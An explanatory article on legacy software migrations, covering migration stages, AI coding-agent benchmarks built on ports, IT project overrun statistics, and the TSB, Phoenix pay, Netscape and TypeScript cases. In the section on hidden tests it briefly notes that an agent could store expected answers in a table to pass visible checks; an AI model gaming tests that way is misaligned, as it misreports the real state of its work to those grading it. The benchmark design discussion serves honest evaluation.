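# Large legacy software migrations as a test of autonomous AI engineering

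## What is a legacy migration, and why use one to test an AI engineer?

A legacy system is software that an organisation still uses but finds costly to change, because of its age, its technology or lost knowledge about how it works. Banks, insurers and government agencies run many such systems. A legacy migration moves one of them to another language, framework, platform or product while keeping the functions its users need. Migrations are slow and risky, and companies now hand parts of them to AI coding agents. Researchers also use migrations to test these agents, because a migration is a long engineering task whose result they can check.

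### Legacy systems and the ways to replace them

*A Survey of Research into Legacy System Migration* (Bisbal, Lawless and colleagues, 1997) adopts a definition of a legacy system as an information system that "significantly resists modification and evolution", and this definition is still common. People who run these systems describe them more favorably. Most of the 26 practitioners interviewed in the Netherlands for *Industrial Perception of Legacy Software Systems and Their Modernization* (Batlajery, Khadka and colleagues, 2014) agreed that a legacy system is old, but they added that it is usually a core system that has worked in production for decades. Age alone is a poor criterion. *Assessing Legacy Software Systems* (Khamis and Aljudebi, 2026) counts any system that has gone five years without a major update, which would include a small, well-understood program that needs no changes.

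An imaginary water company has a billing program written in 1986 in COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s. Every month the program calculates what each household owes from its meter readings and prints the bills. It rounds each charge down to a whole cent before adding them. A household that owes 18.258 euros for water and 9.129 for sewerage therefore gets a bill for 27.37 euros, whereas rounding the total to the nearest cent would give 27.39. The programmer has retired, and the rule is undocumented.

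If the company moves billing to Java and every bill must come out exactly as before, the project is a port, which is a migration that must keep observable behaviour the same while the implementation changes. A port can change more than the language. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 test migrations for AI agents, also includes changes of framework, host platform and build tools.

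In a rewrite, engineers build the replacement from scratch and can change the design and sometimes the behaviour. The company's engineers might round only the total and add online accounts. Or the company could buy a billing product from a vendor. Its staff would write little code, but they would have to configure the product, load their customer data into it, and either pay for changes or accept the vendor's way of rounding.

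All of these count as migrations as long as households keep getting bills. The port is the only one whose output can be checked entirely against the old bills.

### The stages of a project

Someone must first justify the expense of a migration. Bisbal and colleagues place a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of the chance of failure at this stage. The technical stages follow in a rough order and overlap considerably.

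Discovery means finding out what the old system does and what depends on it. Documents are often missing or out of date, so engineers read the code, but even the code may not make the links to other systems clear. Engineers also learn from the system's users. *Patterns of Legacy Displacement* (Cartwright, Horn and Lewis, 2024), an account of the writers' consulting work at the software firm Thoughtworks, describes an organisation whose whole stock-ordering process ran in a Microsoft Access database on a manager's PC. At the water company, discovery ought to turn up both the rounding rule and the file that the program leaves each night for the bank, which uses it to collect direct debits.

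Design determines the structure of the new system and which old behaviours it must keep. Code conversion then produces the new program, seldom by translating line by line. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, a September 2026 account by the AI company Mistral of moving 40,000 lines of Fortran to C++, describes a routine that looped over every cell of a grid and read its inputs from shared global memory. It became a function that takes one set of gas properties and returns one value. The loop moved elsewhere in the program, so a reviewer can no longer compare the old and new code line by line.

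The water company's forty years of data have to move too. Old files often have no central description of their structure, so engineers must work it out from the programs that read the files, then clean the contents. For example, clerks in 1986 might have entered 99/99/99 as the closing date for every open account, and a modern database would reject that date.

Engineers test a port by feeding the same inputs to the old and new systems and looking for different results. Bisbal and colleagues call this back-to-back testing; it is also known as differential testing. They estimated that testing could reasonably take up to 80% of a migration engineer's time. The goal is parity, meaning that the two systems agree on the outputs and effects that matter. Before switching to the new system, the company may also hold a parallel run, in which both systems process the same live work, such as a month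 of real meter readings, and staff compare the resulting bills.

Cutover is the moment or period when live work passes from the old system to the new one. Retiring the old system is a further job, which *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, lists separately from migration. Cartwright and colleagues have repeatedly seen organisations that never get to it. The programme then ends with the old system still in use and without the savings that justified the work.

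### All at once or piece by piece

The water company could switch every household over in a single weekend. Bisbal and colleagues describe a "big bang" approach, in which an organisation redevelops the whole system from scratch. They thought it suitable only for fairly small, non-critical systems with stable functions. A single cutover moves all the work at once onto software that has never run live. The business may also change during the long build, leaving the replacement out of date on its first day.

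The alternative is to replace one part at a time, perhaps the intake of meter readings first and the tariff rules later, while the old program does the rest. The old and new parts must work together, so engineers add a gateway, which is code that translates requests and data between them. They can move the data first and let the old programs reach it through the gateway, or rebuild the programs first and move the data last. Microsoft's *Strangler Fig* describes a cautious way to move to a new database. Engineers first copy the existing data across. The new system then writes to both databases but still reads from the old one as a check. Finally, the new database replaces the old one.

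The name comes from the software writer Martin Fowler, who compared gradual replacement to a vine that grows around a tree until the tree dies. In *Strangler Fig*, Fowler (2024) concedes that the temporary code looks like waste but argues that lower risk and earlier benefits justify it. Bisbal and colleagues were less sure, because many old systems are too badly structured to split cleanly, and a gateway can be so hard to build that gradual replacement ends up riskier. Fowler bases his preference on consulting experience rather than a count of projects, and he agrees that finding places to divide a system takes considerable work.

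Experts disagree more sharply about parity, or whether the new system should do exactly what the old one did. Bisbal and colleagues advise against adding any function during a migration, because comparing outputs works only while both systems do the same thing. Fowler has seen plans to rebuild the same system fail most of the time, because existing behaviour is hard to pin down and much of it is no longer wanted. Cartwright and colleagues describe a client that ran a series of modernisation programmes, each three to five years long, and retired none of its old systems. They name the wish for identical features as one cause. The migrations that are easiest to grade are therefore a kind that some experienced practitioners advise against.

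### Agents, harnesses, oracles and hidden tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a task. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, for example, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a read-only folder of old Visual Basic 6 source code, a template for the new C# project, written instructions and one standard prompt. The agent could compile, run and revise its work as often as it needed, without human feedback.

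The harness is the program that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text the model can see) and runs it in a loop. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* test, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. According to Epoch AI, its harness provides a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs the visible tests, and condenses the session record when the record gets too long for the model. A different harness can change how far the same model gets, so a score reflects both the model and the harness.

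An oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, and in a port it is usually the old system. Agents in MirrorCode can run the original program with any arguments and observe its output. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) makes parity with the COBOL system the condition for accepting the new Java code.

Hidden tests are scoring checks that the agent cannot see while it works. Without them, an agent could store the expected answers in a table and look them up. Epoch AI holds back 34% of its tests on average for this reason.

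### The case for migration as a test

Large programming tasks are hard to mark because someone must first write down what a correct result would be. In a port, the old system supplies the correct results. Hong and colleagues recorded 130,118 expected results by running their 20 original projects, with no separate specification. Matching the old system's output is not enough, however, because an agent that returned the water company's COBOL unchanged would match every bill. Hong and colleagues therefore set a migration condition, that the new technology builds the product and the old technology is gone, and a preservation condition, that observable behaviour is unchanged.

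Migrations also take a long time. Bisbal and colleagues gave five to ten years as the typical length of a whole project. Tests for AI agents are much smaller, though still large by the standards of AI evaluation, where many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task. One MirrorCode program is a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild. Even two weeks is long enough for an early design mistake to spoil later work, which can hardly happen in a one-hour bug fix.

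There is commercial demand for legacy migration. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), another benchmark, explains its choice of tasks by noting that COBOL still runs the core transaction systems of many of the largest banks, insurers and government agencies. According to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026), banks spend up to 85% of their technology budgets on keeping decades-old systems running, and the network equipment maker Cisco has given a single engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years. Cisco's plan does not yet show that this approach works.

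Finally, people have been migrating legacy software for decades, and their projects have left behind budgets, deadlines and post-mortems. Few other tasks used to test agents have a comparable record of how well people did.

Contamination, the presence of a test's source code or answers in a model's training data, weakens the case somewhat. It is likely wherever a benchmark uses open-source programs. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs that had passed its screen for memorisation and failed on some that had shown signs of it, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the results. Epoch AI does not rule out that it helps.

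### Converting code and completing a migration

If an agent turns the billing program into Java that prints every bill correctly, it has converted a codebase. To complete the migration, someone must also find the bank's nightly file, clean and move forty years of records, compare both systems on live work, choose a night for the switch, plan how to reverse it if it fails, and turn off the old machine. Some of this requires authority as well as skill. For example, only the company can decide whether to start charging households the extra two cents.

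Most tests of agents concern the conversion. Alves and colleagues kept the old database to avoid the problems of moving data, and the engineer who maintains the system checked the results himself. Hong and colleagues give the agent a sealed container and grade the files it produces there. Both are fair ways to study conversion, but neither includes a cutover.

Two sources give rough, unmeasured estimates of how much lies beyond the code, but they define it differently. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, says translation is only half the challenge and the other half is preserving business logic, arithmetic precision and behaviour in production. Good hidden tests can check much of that. Cartwright and colleagues attribute at most 50% of the legacy problem to technology and the rest to leadership, organisational structure and ways of working, which no test suite covers.

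The two claims therefore need different evidence. A claim that the code has been converted needs only evidence that the new code has really replaced the old and matches its behaviour on tests the agent never saw. A claim that the migration is complete needs evidence that live work runs on the new system, that the data in the two systems agree, and that the organisation has switched the old system off.

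## How often do human-led migrations overrun or fail?

In the best records, which cover IT projects of all kinds, a typical project finishes close to its budget, but roughly one in six costs far more than planned. None of the large datasets separates out legacy migrations, so the failure rates people quote for migrations come from surveys, single cases or IT projects in general.

### The large datasets

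Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared the budgets and expected benefits of 1,471 IT projects with their actual costs and benefits. The projects cost $167 million on average. Public agencies ran 92% of them, and 83% were in the United States. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was what the researchers call a black swan, a rare and extreme event. These projects overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%.

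The 27% average overrun combines very uneven results. If a sixth of the projects overran by 200%, they alone add 33 percentage points to a simple average, so the other projects must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

In 2012 the consulting firm McKinsey and the University of Oxford reported on a database of more than 5,400 IT projects in *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* (Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz). On average, projects with initial budgets above $15 million ran 45% over budget and 7% over schedule, and delivered 56% less value than predicted. Software projects ran 66% over budget and 33% over schedule. Each extra year of planned duration added 15% to cost overruns. The share of black swans was 17%, almost the same as in the 2011 study, but this is not independent confirmation, because a footnote describes the 2011 article as drawing on the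 same database.

The third dataset consists mostly of smaller projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. For the 4,677 projects where actual cost could be divided by estimated cost, the median ratio was 1.0, so projects came in under budget about as often as over it. The mean was 1.8. Nine projects exactly on budget and a tenth at nine times its budget would give the same median and mean.

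This sample probably makes IT projects look more successful than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted supplied data, and those firms kept formal records of estimates and results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also left out cancelled projects, because organisations seldom track what those projects finally cost.

### What a power-law tail means

Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, so that X = 2 means twice the budget. In a power-law tail, the chance that X exceeds a value x falls as a power of x:

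P(X > x) ∝ x^(-a)

Each doubling of x then cuts the probability by the same factor, 2^a. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve that many planners assume, each equal increase in x cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last, so very large overruns are practically impossible.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. Their fitted exponent of 2.3 describes the probability density. Integrating the density lowers the exponent by one, so the share of these projects that cost more than x times their estimate is (x/2)^(-1.3). By this formula, about 41% of them cost more than four times their estimate and 12% cost more than ten times.

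The exponent a also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and variance. The mean is finite when a is above 1 and the variance when a is above 2, so with a = 1.3 only the mean is finite. The mean adds up each value of x times its density, and these terms shrink as x^(-1.3), which is fast enough for a finite total. The variance uses x squared, so its terms shrink only as x^(-0.3) and the total grows without limit. In practice, a standard deviation calculated from past projects does not converge as projects are added, because a larger overrun eventually raises it again. The expected largest overrun also grows roughly as the number of projects to the power 0.77, so it is almost six times as large with ten times as many projects.

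Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the mean cost overrun for IT projects does not exist. They point to fits of the tail that start between 7.1 and 18.8 times the budget, where the density exponent drops below 2 and a falls below 1. Their conclusion seems too strong, because whether a mean exists depends on the most extreme values, and few projects lie that far out. Their best fit to the tail as a whole does have a mean.

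The most extreme ratio is also a poor guide to big migrations, because it comes from a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. A $50 million migration that grew by the same factor would cost $14 billion. But the researchers found similar tails when they split the sample into three groups by size, so small projects do not explain the whole pattern. Half of the estimates were below about $0.7 million, so even the group with the largest projects must include many that are much smaller than the replacement of a bank's main system.

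The share of projects in the tail is less clear, because the paper puts it at 26.5% of observations but counts only 495 of 4,677, or 11%. Delays look less extreme than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the density exponent was 3.3, so a is 2.3 and the variance is finite.

One possible cause of the long tail is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one spreads to others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each. About half the components had no links, while one was linked to 75 others. A random component overran, and the overrun spread at full size to everything connected to it. The simulated costs also fitted a power law, but their tail began at almost 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The simulation therefore shows that linked components can produce a heavy tail, but it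 is weak evidence that they produced the one in the real data.

### Why a typical overrun misleads a planner

*Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT projects, found that the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected. If the water company from the previous section budgeted €10 million for its billing migration, a planner relying on this finding would keep that budget and ask for some extra months.

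The same analysis gives a 28% chance of an ordinary overrun, typically 47%, which would bring the cost to €14.7 million. It gives a further 18% chance of a black swan, typically 130% over budget, which would bring the cost to €23 million. If every other project landed exactly on budget, the expected cost would be about €13.7 million. That figure is not much use as a budget because it is more than the company needs in most cases and €9 million too little in the case of a black swan.

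The company has an almost one-in-five chance of needing another €13 million, so it should ask whether it could find the money. If an organisation starts five such projects and they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one becomes a black swan.

### The dispute over the Standish figures

Many claims about failing software projects go back to the 1994 *Chaos Report* by the Standish Group, a research firm. The report classed 16.2% of projects as successful, meaning on time, on budget and with every function originally specified. It classed 52.7% as "challenged", meaning late, over budget and missing features, and found that 31.1% had been cancelled. Read literally, these definitions leave no category for a project that finished late but on budget and with all its features.

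Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, object that these definitions measure only how well people estimated cost, time and functions. By these definitions, a system that serves its users well for twenty years is not a success if it was delivered a month late. The measure is also one-sided, because finishing far below the estimate never counts against a project. Managers can therefore raise their success rate by padding their estimates, which makes the estimates less accurate. Standish also averages figures from organisations whose estimates are biased in different and unknown directions, and Eveleens and Verhoef consider the result meaningless.

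A low success rate can come from unbiased forecasting as well as from bad engineering. Suppose an organisation's estimates are unbiased, so that each project has an even chance of meeting each of its targets for cost, deadline and planned functions. If the three outcomes were independent, only 12.5% of projects would meet all the targets, which is below the Standish rate. The actual share would be higher because late projects also tend to be expensive.

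Eveleens and Verhoef also applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects. The resulting figures did not reflect how the projects had gone. Standish has since changed its definition of success to require a satisfactory result. In its *CHAOS Report 2015*, 36% of that year's projects were successful under the old definition and 29% under the new one. The failure rate was 19% under both.

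Cancellations are harder to dismiss than overruns, since they do not depend on how good the original estimate was. BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes a study of 214 information systems projects in the European Union between 1998 and 2005. Organisations cancelled 51, or 23.8%, mostly during design and coding. Of the 163 that finished, 69 were late or over budget, and the other 94, or 44% of all the projects, were not. BCS also states that only one project in eight is truly successful in time, cost and quality. That lower figure must rest on judgements of quality, for which BCS gives no count.

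### Figures for migrations alone

*Key Factors in Legacy Systems Migration*, a 2006 conference paper by Stamati, Stamati and Martakos, states in its abstract that over 80% of migrations exceed their budgets. The abstract gives no reference, and the body of the paper neither repeats the figure nor contains data that could support it. *Legacy Migration as Planned Organizational Change*, written two years earlier by three of the same researchers and a colleague, opens with the remark that such projects tend to fail. It cites earlier books and articles there but gives no failure rate.

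The 2006 paper describes a single migration, of a Greek public organisation's supply-chain system with millions of lines of COBOL and little documentation. The contractor kept the core COBOL and built a new database and interface around it. The project needed far more labour than planned, but it was delivered after eight months and its steering committee judged it a success. The 80% figure could be about right, but it should not be cited as a measurement.

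The most recent figures cover customers of SAP, the German company whose software runs finance, inventory and payroll at many large firms. These customers are moving from an older product to a newer one, S/4HANA, before support for the old one ends. *Only 15% of SAP Migrations Are on Time and on Budget* (Jones and Cadigan, 2026) reports that 58% of these migrations were both late and over budget, and 27% were one or the other.

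Jones and Cadigan work for ISG, a research and advisory firm. The study draws on a survey of more than 200 senior decision-makers and on the firm's own advisory work, according to ISG's *Firms Moving to SAP S/4HANA Prioritize Short-Term Stability Over Long-Term Transformation* (2026). ISG recommends clearer governance and independent oversight, which is the kind of help that advisers sell, and this is a reason to look at how it obtained its answers. The trade publication Techstrong IT reports that the respondents came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees, at various stages of migration, and that some were still evaluating their options. The percentages therefore partly reflect how managers saw unfinished projects, and those that were on budget at the time could still overrun. The survey results also don't include the size of the overruns, so a migration that is 2% over budget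 counts the same as one that has doubled in cost.

Other consultancies publish similar numbers for IT in general. In a 2024 BCG survey of more than 1,000 executives, respondents forecast that over two-thirds of large technology programmes would not meet their time, budget or scope targets. McKinsey claims on *IT project optimization*, a page advertising its services, that almost 90% of large projects have substantial cost overruns. In a 2012 article, it wrote that half of large projects "massively blow their budget". The two figures may use different thresholds, but the page does not state the one it uses.

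A smaller study, *Fast Tracking Economic Advantage* (Sweeney, 2026), looks only at the replacement of core systems. To learn what makes these projects slow and expensive, Sweeney interviewed leaders at 23 Australian organisations that had upgraded or migrated such systems. The study cannot give a failure rate because it has only 23 cases, which were chosen for that purpose.

### Choosing a reference class

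A reference class is the group of past projects that a planner uses to forecast a new one. For a legacy migration, the available classes are either large but general or small but specific.

| Source | Migrations only? | Cancelled projects | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | No | Not stated | Cost and schedule overrun |
| Bloch and colleagues | No | Not stated | Overrun and lost benefits, budgets above $15 million |
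| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | No | Left out | Actual cost divided by estimate |
| Standish Group | No | Counted | Share that met the original plan |
| BCS | No | Counted | Share cancelled, late or over budget |
| ISG | Yes, SAP only | Not stated | Share reported late or over budget |
| Sweeney | Yes, with upgrades | Not stated | Causes of delay and cost |

Stated failure rates for migrations are therefore usually rates for IT projects in general, applied on the assumption that migrations are similar. Migrations might do worse than other IT projects because of undocumented code and old data, or better because engineers can check the new system against the old one. These datasets can't show which effect is larger.

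A small, specific class of projects will often include none of the most extreme overruns. If 11% of projects more than double in cost and 12% of those exceed ten times their budget, a sample of 23 has only about a one in four chance of including one of these tenfold cases.

The evidence conflicts even for one type of software. SAP's main products are enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, standard software that runs a company's main business functions. In the 2022 dataset, ERP projects had the lowest average cost ratio of any type, 1.3, and a median of 0.9, so at least half came in under budget. But *Overspend?* gives standard software the highest risk of becoming a black swan, and ISG's respondents said at least 58% of their SAP migrations were over budget. These sources cover different years and kinds of project, and company records of finished work are likely to look better than managers'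 accounts of work in progress.

Overruns may also depend on whether the owner is public or private. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between the two in 2011, but in the 2022 data public projects averaged 2.1 times their estimates and private ones 1.4. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* also reports that public projects miss their targets more often. A government agency replacing a benefits system should probably not rely on the private average.

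Cost overruns also don't capture a failure specific to migrations, in which the organisation keeps paying for the old system as well as the new one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues exclude maintenance and operating costs, so such a project can still count as on budget. Jones and Cadigan write that companies often never fully turn off their old SAP systems.

The water company could justify very different budgets using the 2022 paper alone. Its €10 million estimate becomes €9 million if the company compares its project with the median ERP project, €13 million with the average ERP project and €18 million with the average project of any type.

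## What went wrong in well-documented migrations and rewrites?

Investigators closely examined two failures, one at the British bank TSB and one in the Canadian government's payroll. In both, managers switched to new systems before testing them properly. Netscape's rewrite of its browser had no such inquiry, and the debate about it goes back to an outsider's essay. The team that ported Microsoft's TypeScript compiler reported that the port went well.

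### TSB's new banking platform

When TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, its customers' accounts stayed on Lloyds' computers. TSB's new owner, the Spanish banking group Sabadell, planned to move the accounts of TSB's roughly 5.2 million customers to Proteo4UK, a UK version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabis, an IT company in the Sabadell group, led the work, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*.

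Planning and testing took more than four years. IT Europa reports that TSB moved some services early, including cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app. The main move was a single cutover in April 2018, which ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big bang' approach to migration* calls a "big bang".

Customers then could not log in. Computer Weekly reported that some saw money disappear from their accounts and others could see strangers' accounts. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some of them for several weeks, and fraud attacks surged, according to *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). *TSB hit with 48m fine over operational failings* (Mortgage Solutions, 2022) reports that every branch had problems and that TSB did not resolve them satisfactorily until December.

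TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to find out why its 2018 migration went wrong. The firm concluded that the bank "went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete", as quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*. The platform could not yet support all of TSB's customers, and Sabis was not ready to run it.

Testing had not shown whether the platform could handle the load. Non-functional tests check properties such as speed and capacity, for example whether a million customers can log in on the same morning. A system that calculates every balance correctly can still fail them. According to the passages that Tech Monitor quotes from the review, TSB and Sabis had no separate environment for performance tests, so they tested on the production system. That system was already running the services that had moved early,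 and engineers had to limit their tests to protect those services. The early stages of the migration therefore made the last one harder to test, although moving in stages normally lowers risk.

The performance tests also covered only one of the two new data centres. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes a then board member as saying that, if this finding was right, Sabis had "rolled the dice" without the board's knowledge.

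TSB did not assess Sabis as it would have assessed an outside supplier, because the two companies had the same owner. The review also criticised the board, which had asked some pertinent questions but left out certain "common sense challenges". TSB's chairman apologised to customers but said the review did not give the full picture of the migration.

Computer Weekly quotes a description of a similar bank migration that IBM worked on. The engineers ran several trial migrations, reversed each one and fixed the problems it had exposed. The bank then opened the new platform to project members, followed by staff and selected groups of customers, and moved existing customers last. IBM sells this kind of work, so the description may be flattering, but it shows that a bank can test a platform in live use without risking every account.

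The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, according to Lunn. In December 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022) and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2022), both after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

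Both regulators found failings that went beyond a single bad decision in April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority dates TSB's breaches from December 2015, more than two years before the cutover. The Financial Conduct Authority faulted TSB for how it organised and controlled the programme and for failing to manage the risks of outsourcing.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Under the plan described in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), IBM would customise PeopleSoft, a commercial payroll product, to create Phoenix. A new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, would take over payroll for 46 departments and agencies, with 550 positions replacing about 1,200. The budget was 310 million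 Canadian dollars, half of it for the software, and the government expected to save about $70 million a year.

The government's pay rules are numerous and complicated. For example, an employee who fills in for a superior earns acting pay, and a union agreement can raise pay retroactively, which requires recalculating past pay. In spring 2012, after the planning phase, IBM said that building and introducing Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million.

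The Public Services and Procurement Canada executives in charge of Phoenix cut the work to fit the budget and did not consider asking for more money. They deferred or removed more than 100 pay functions, including retroactive pay and the automatic calculation of some acting pay, and decided not to test some others. They also assigned fewer people and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. Phoenix might have been recorded as on budget in a dataset that compares only the cost of building a system with its estimate, as some in the previous section do.

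The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that pay advisors were supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing. About 16 of the other 81 had failed their tests, and the department did not retest them. Roughly two in five of the sampled functions were therefore missing or had failed their last test.

The department never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a pilot in one department, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015. They cited major defects in critical functions and unstable software, which are the kinds of problems a pilot is meant to find, and a lack of time to reschedule without delaying the launch.

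The pay centre was already struggling with the old system. Before centralisation, an advisor handled 184 employees' files on average. The plan assumed each advisor would handle 200 after centralisation and 400 once Phoenix arrived. In July 2015 the department knew that advisors in Miramichi, many of them new to the job, could handle only about 150. The executives kept the target and later transferred the remaining 92,000 files, which left each advisor with over two and a half times the load they had shown they could manage.

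Other warnings came just before launch. In January 2016, departments reported errors in the data copied from the old system, which put hundreds of employees at risk of being paid incorrectly or not at all. Thirteen days before launch, in a report for the government's Treasury Board Secretariat, the consulting firm Gartner advised starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and running the old system in parallel in case Phoenix failed. The executives did not consider the report before going ahead.

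In a second outside review, the company S.i. Systems judged Phoenix ready. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that this review was not independent, because the Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers and approved a list of interviewees that contained only project staff. The reviewers' conclusion also conflicted with the concerns they raised about security and untested contingency plans. The deputy minister, the department's most senior official, could get information about the project only from the same executives.

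Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. About 30% of employees had an error in their pay of 6 April, and 51% had one a year later. By the end of June 2017, the government had more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments to correct and over 494,500 outstanding pay requests. The contingency plan was of little use. It mostly dealt with Phoenix failing to run at all, and all but one of its scenarios kept Phoenix in use while staff looked for a solution.

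The auditors called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". In June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing the pay problems at more than $5 billion, according to GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*. That equals more than 70 years of the savings that were supposed to pay for the project.

Phoenix is still running. A commercial product called Dayforce will replace it, along with 30 separate human resources systems. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary cost of more than $4.2 billion, which excludes important costs that departments will bear in the move. Planning is due to last until June 2027, and the first three organisations are due to switch that year.

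This time the government is taking several precautions that Phoenix lacked. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes cleaning the data before moving it, testing in parallel and running pilots in three organisations. The old system will keep running until everyone has moved. The auditors concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay.

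It has been slower to simplify the pay rules. A study by the consultancy Goss Gilroy had named simplification as a key lesson of Phoenix, because complicated rules require costly customisation and manual work. Officials and unions agreed in 2018 on changes that make retroactive pay easier to process, but by the end of September 2025 they had not agreed on further simplification. By then the department was ordering three custom applications, at almost $4 million a year, so that Dayforce could process the existing rules.

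The backlog is a second risk because old errors could pass into the new system. At the end of September 2025 it stood at over 233,000 transactions, 66% of them more than a year old. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that the total number of all transactions waiting at the pay centre had fallen by 412,000, or 65%, from its January 2018 peak, which implies that about 222,000 were still waiting in March 2026.

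In January 2026 the department also shortened the rollout by about three years, partly to avoid the expense of running two pay systems for so long. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that the shorter schedule could create new risks. Phoenix's executives had also saved money by compressing a schedule, though they had cut the tests first.

### Netscape's rewrite and the argument about old code

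Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. After version 4.0, its programmers rewrote the browser from scratch. The next release, version 6.0, reached its first public beta almost three years after 4.0, and Netscape's market share collapsed in the meantime. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, written when the beta came out, the programmer and blogger Joel Spolsky (2000) called the rewrite the "single worst strategic mistake" that a software company can make.

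Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, summarises the essay as making two arguments. The first is that old code contains years of fixes for odd situations that came up in real use, and that these fixes are often documented nowhere else. Suppose the water company's billing program contains three unexplained lines that treat a meter reading lower than last month's as a new meter. Someone added them after a household received a bill for a million litres. A new programmer would mistake them for clutter, and a team that starts from scratch will probably repeat the billing error.

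The second argument is that a company cannot improve its product during the time it spends rebuilding what it already has, while its competitors can keep improving theirs. This would hold even if the old code contained no hidden knowledge.

Netscape's rewrite produced Netscape 6, as a commenter points out on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Firefox was a streamlined descendant of it, and version 1.0 came seven years after Netscape 4.0. Defenders of the rewrite usually cite Firefox's great success, which does show that the new code was worth something. But a company that needs its product to stay competitive cannot wait seven years, and a bank or a payroll office certainly can't.

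It is harder to say how much the rewrite hurt Netscape, because Microsoft was giving away its rival browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and Netscape might have lost most of its users anyway. In *Things We Still Do, Twenty Years Onward*, Sprengers (2022) describes Spolsky's essay as an outsider's post-mortem. He accepts that Netscape probably lost its advantage because of the delay, but he thinks that starting again is sometimes right.

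Landley agrees with most of Spolsky's advice and points to a middle course. When developers of the open-source operating system Linux replace old code, they tend to change it into the new code step by step. Each intermediate version still works, so users can notice soon after a fix is lost. At Netscape, by contrast, nearly three years passed before the public could try the new browser.

### Microsoft's port of the TypeScript compiler

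The TypeScript programming language adds types to JavaScript, the language of web pages. A type states what kind of value a variable may hold, and the compiler reports an error when code breaks that rule. The compiler was written in TypeScript and had become slow on large projects. Microsoft announced a version in Go, which compiles to fast native code, in *A 10x Faster TypeScript* (March 2025).

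The old TypeScript compiler was in daily use and under active development, and its original designer, Anders Hejlsberg, was still in charge. In these respects it was far easier to move than most legacy systems. But according to *Why Microsoft Chose Go to Rewrite TypeScript*, a blog post about a talk by a member of the team, TypeScript has no formal specification, so the language is defined by roughly 150,000 lines of compiler code. That made the compiler just as hard to move as other legacy systems in this respect.

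The team decided at the start to port the compiler rather than rewrite it, and explained why in an online discussion, *Why a port instead of a rewrite?* When a programmer has not stated a type, the compiler often has several correct ones to choose from, and a different choice can break a program that worked before. The team cites Hyrum's law, which says that once enough people use a system, somebody depends on every detail of its behaviour, including the bugs. A new design would have had different bugs and limits. It would also have meant repeating about 100 engineer-years of work, and users would have waited several years for anything useful.

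Copying the old code's structure avoids much of this. New code that builds the same internal objects and goes through the same steps should reach the same results, even in cases no test covers. Bug fixes also carry over easily between the two versions, which mattered because the team had to maintain both for a while.

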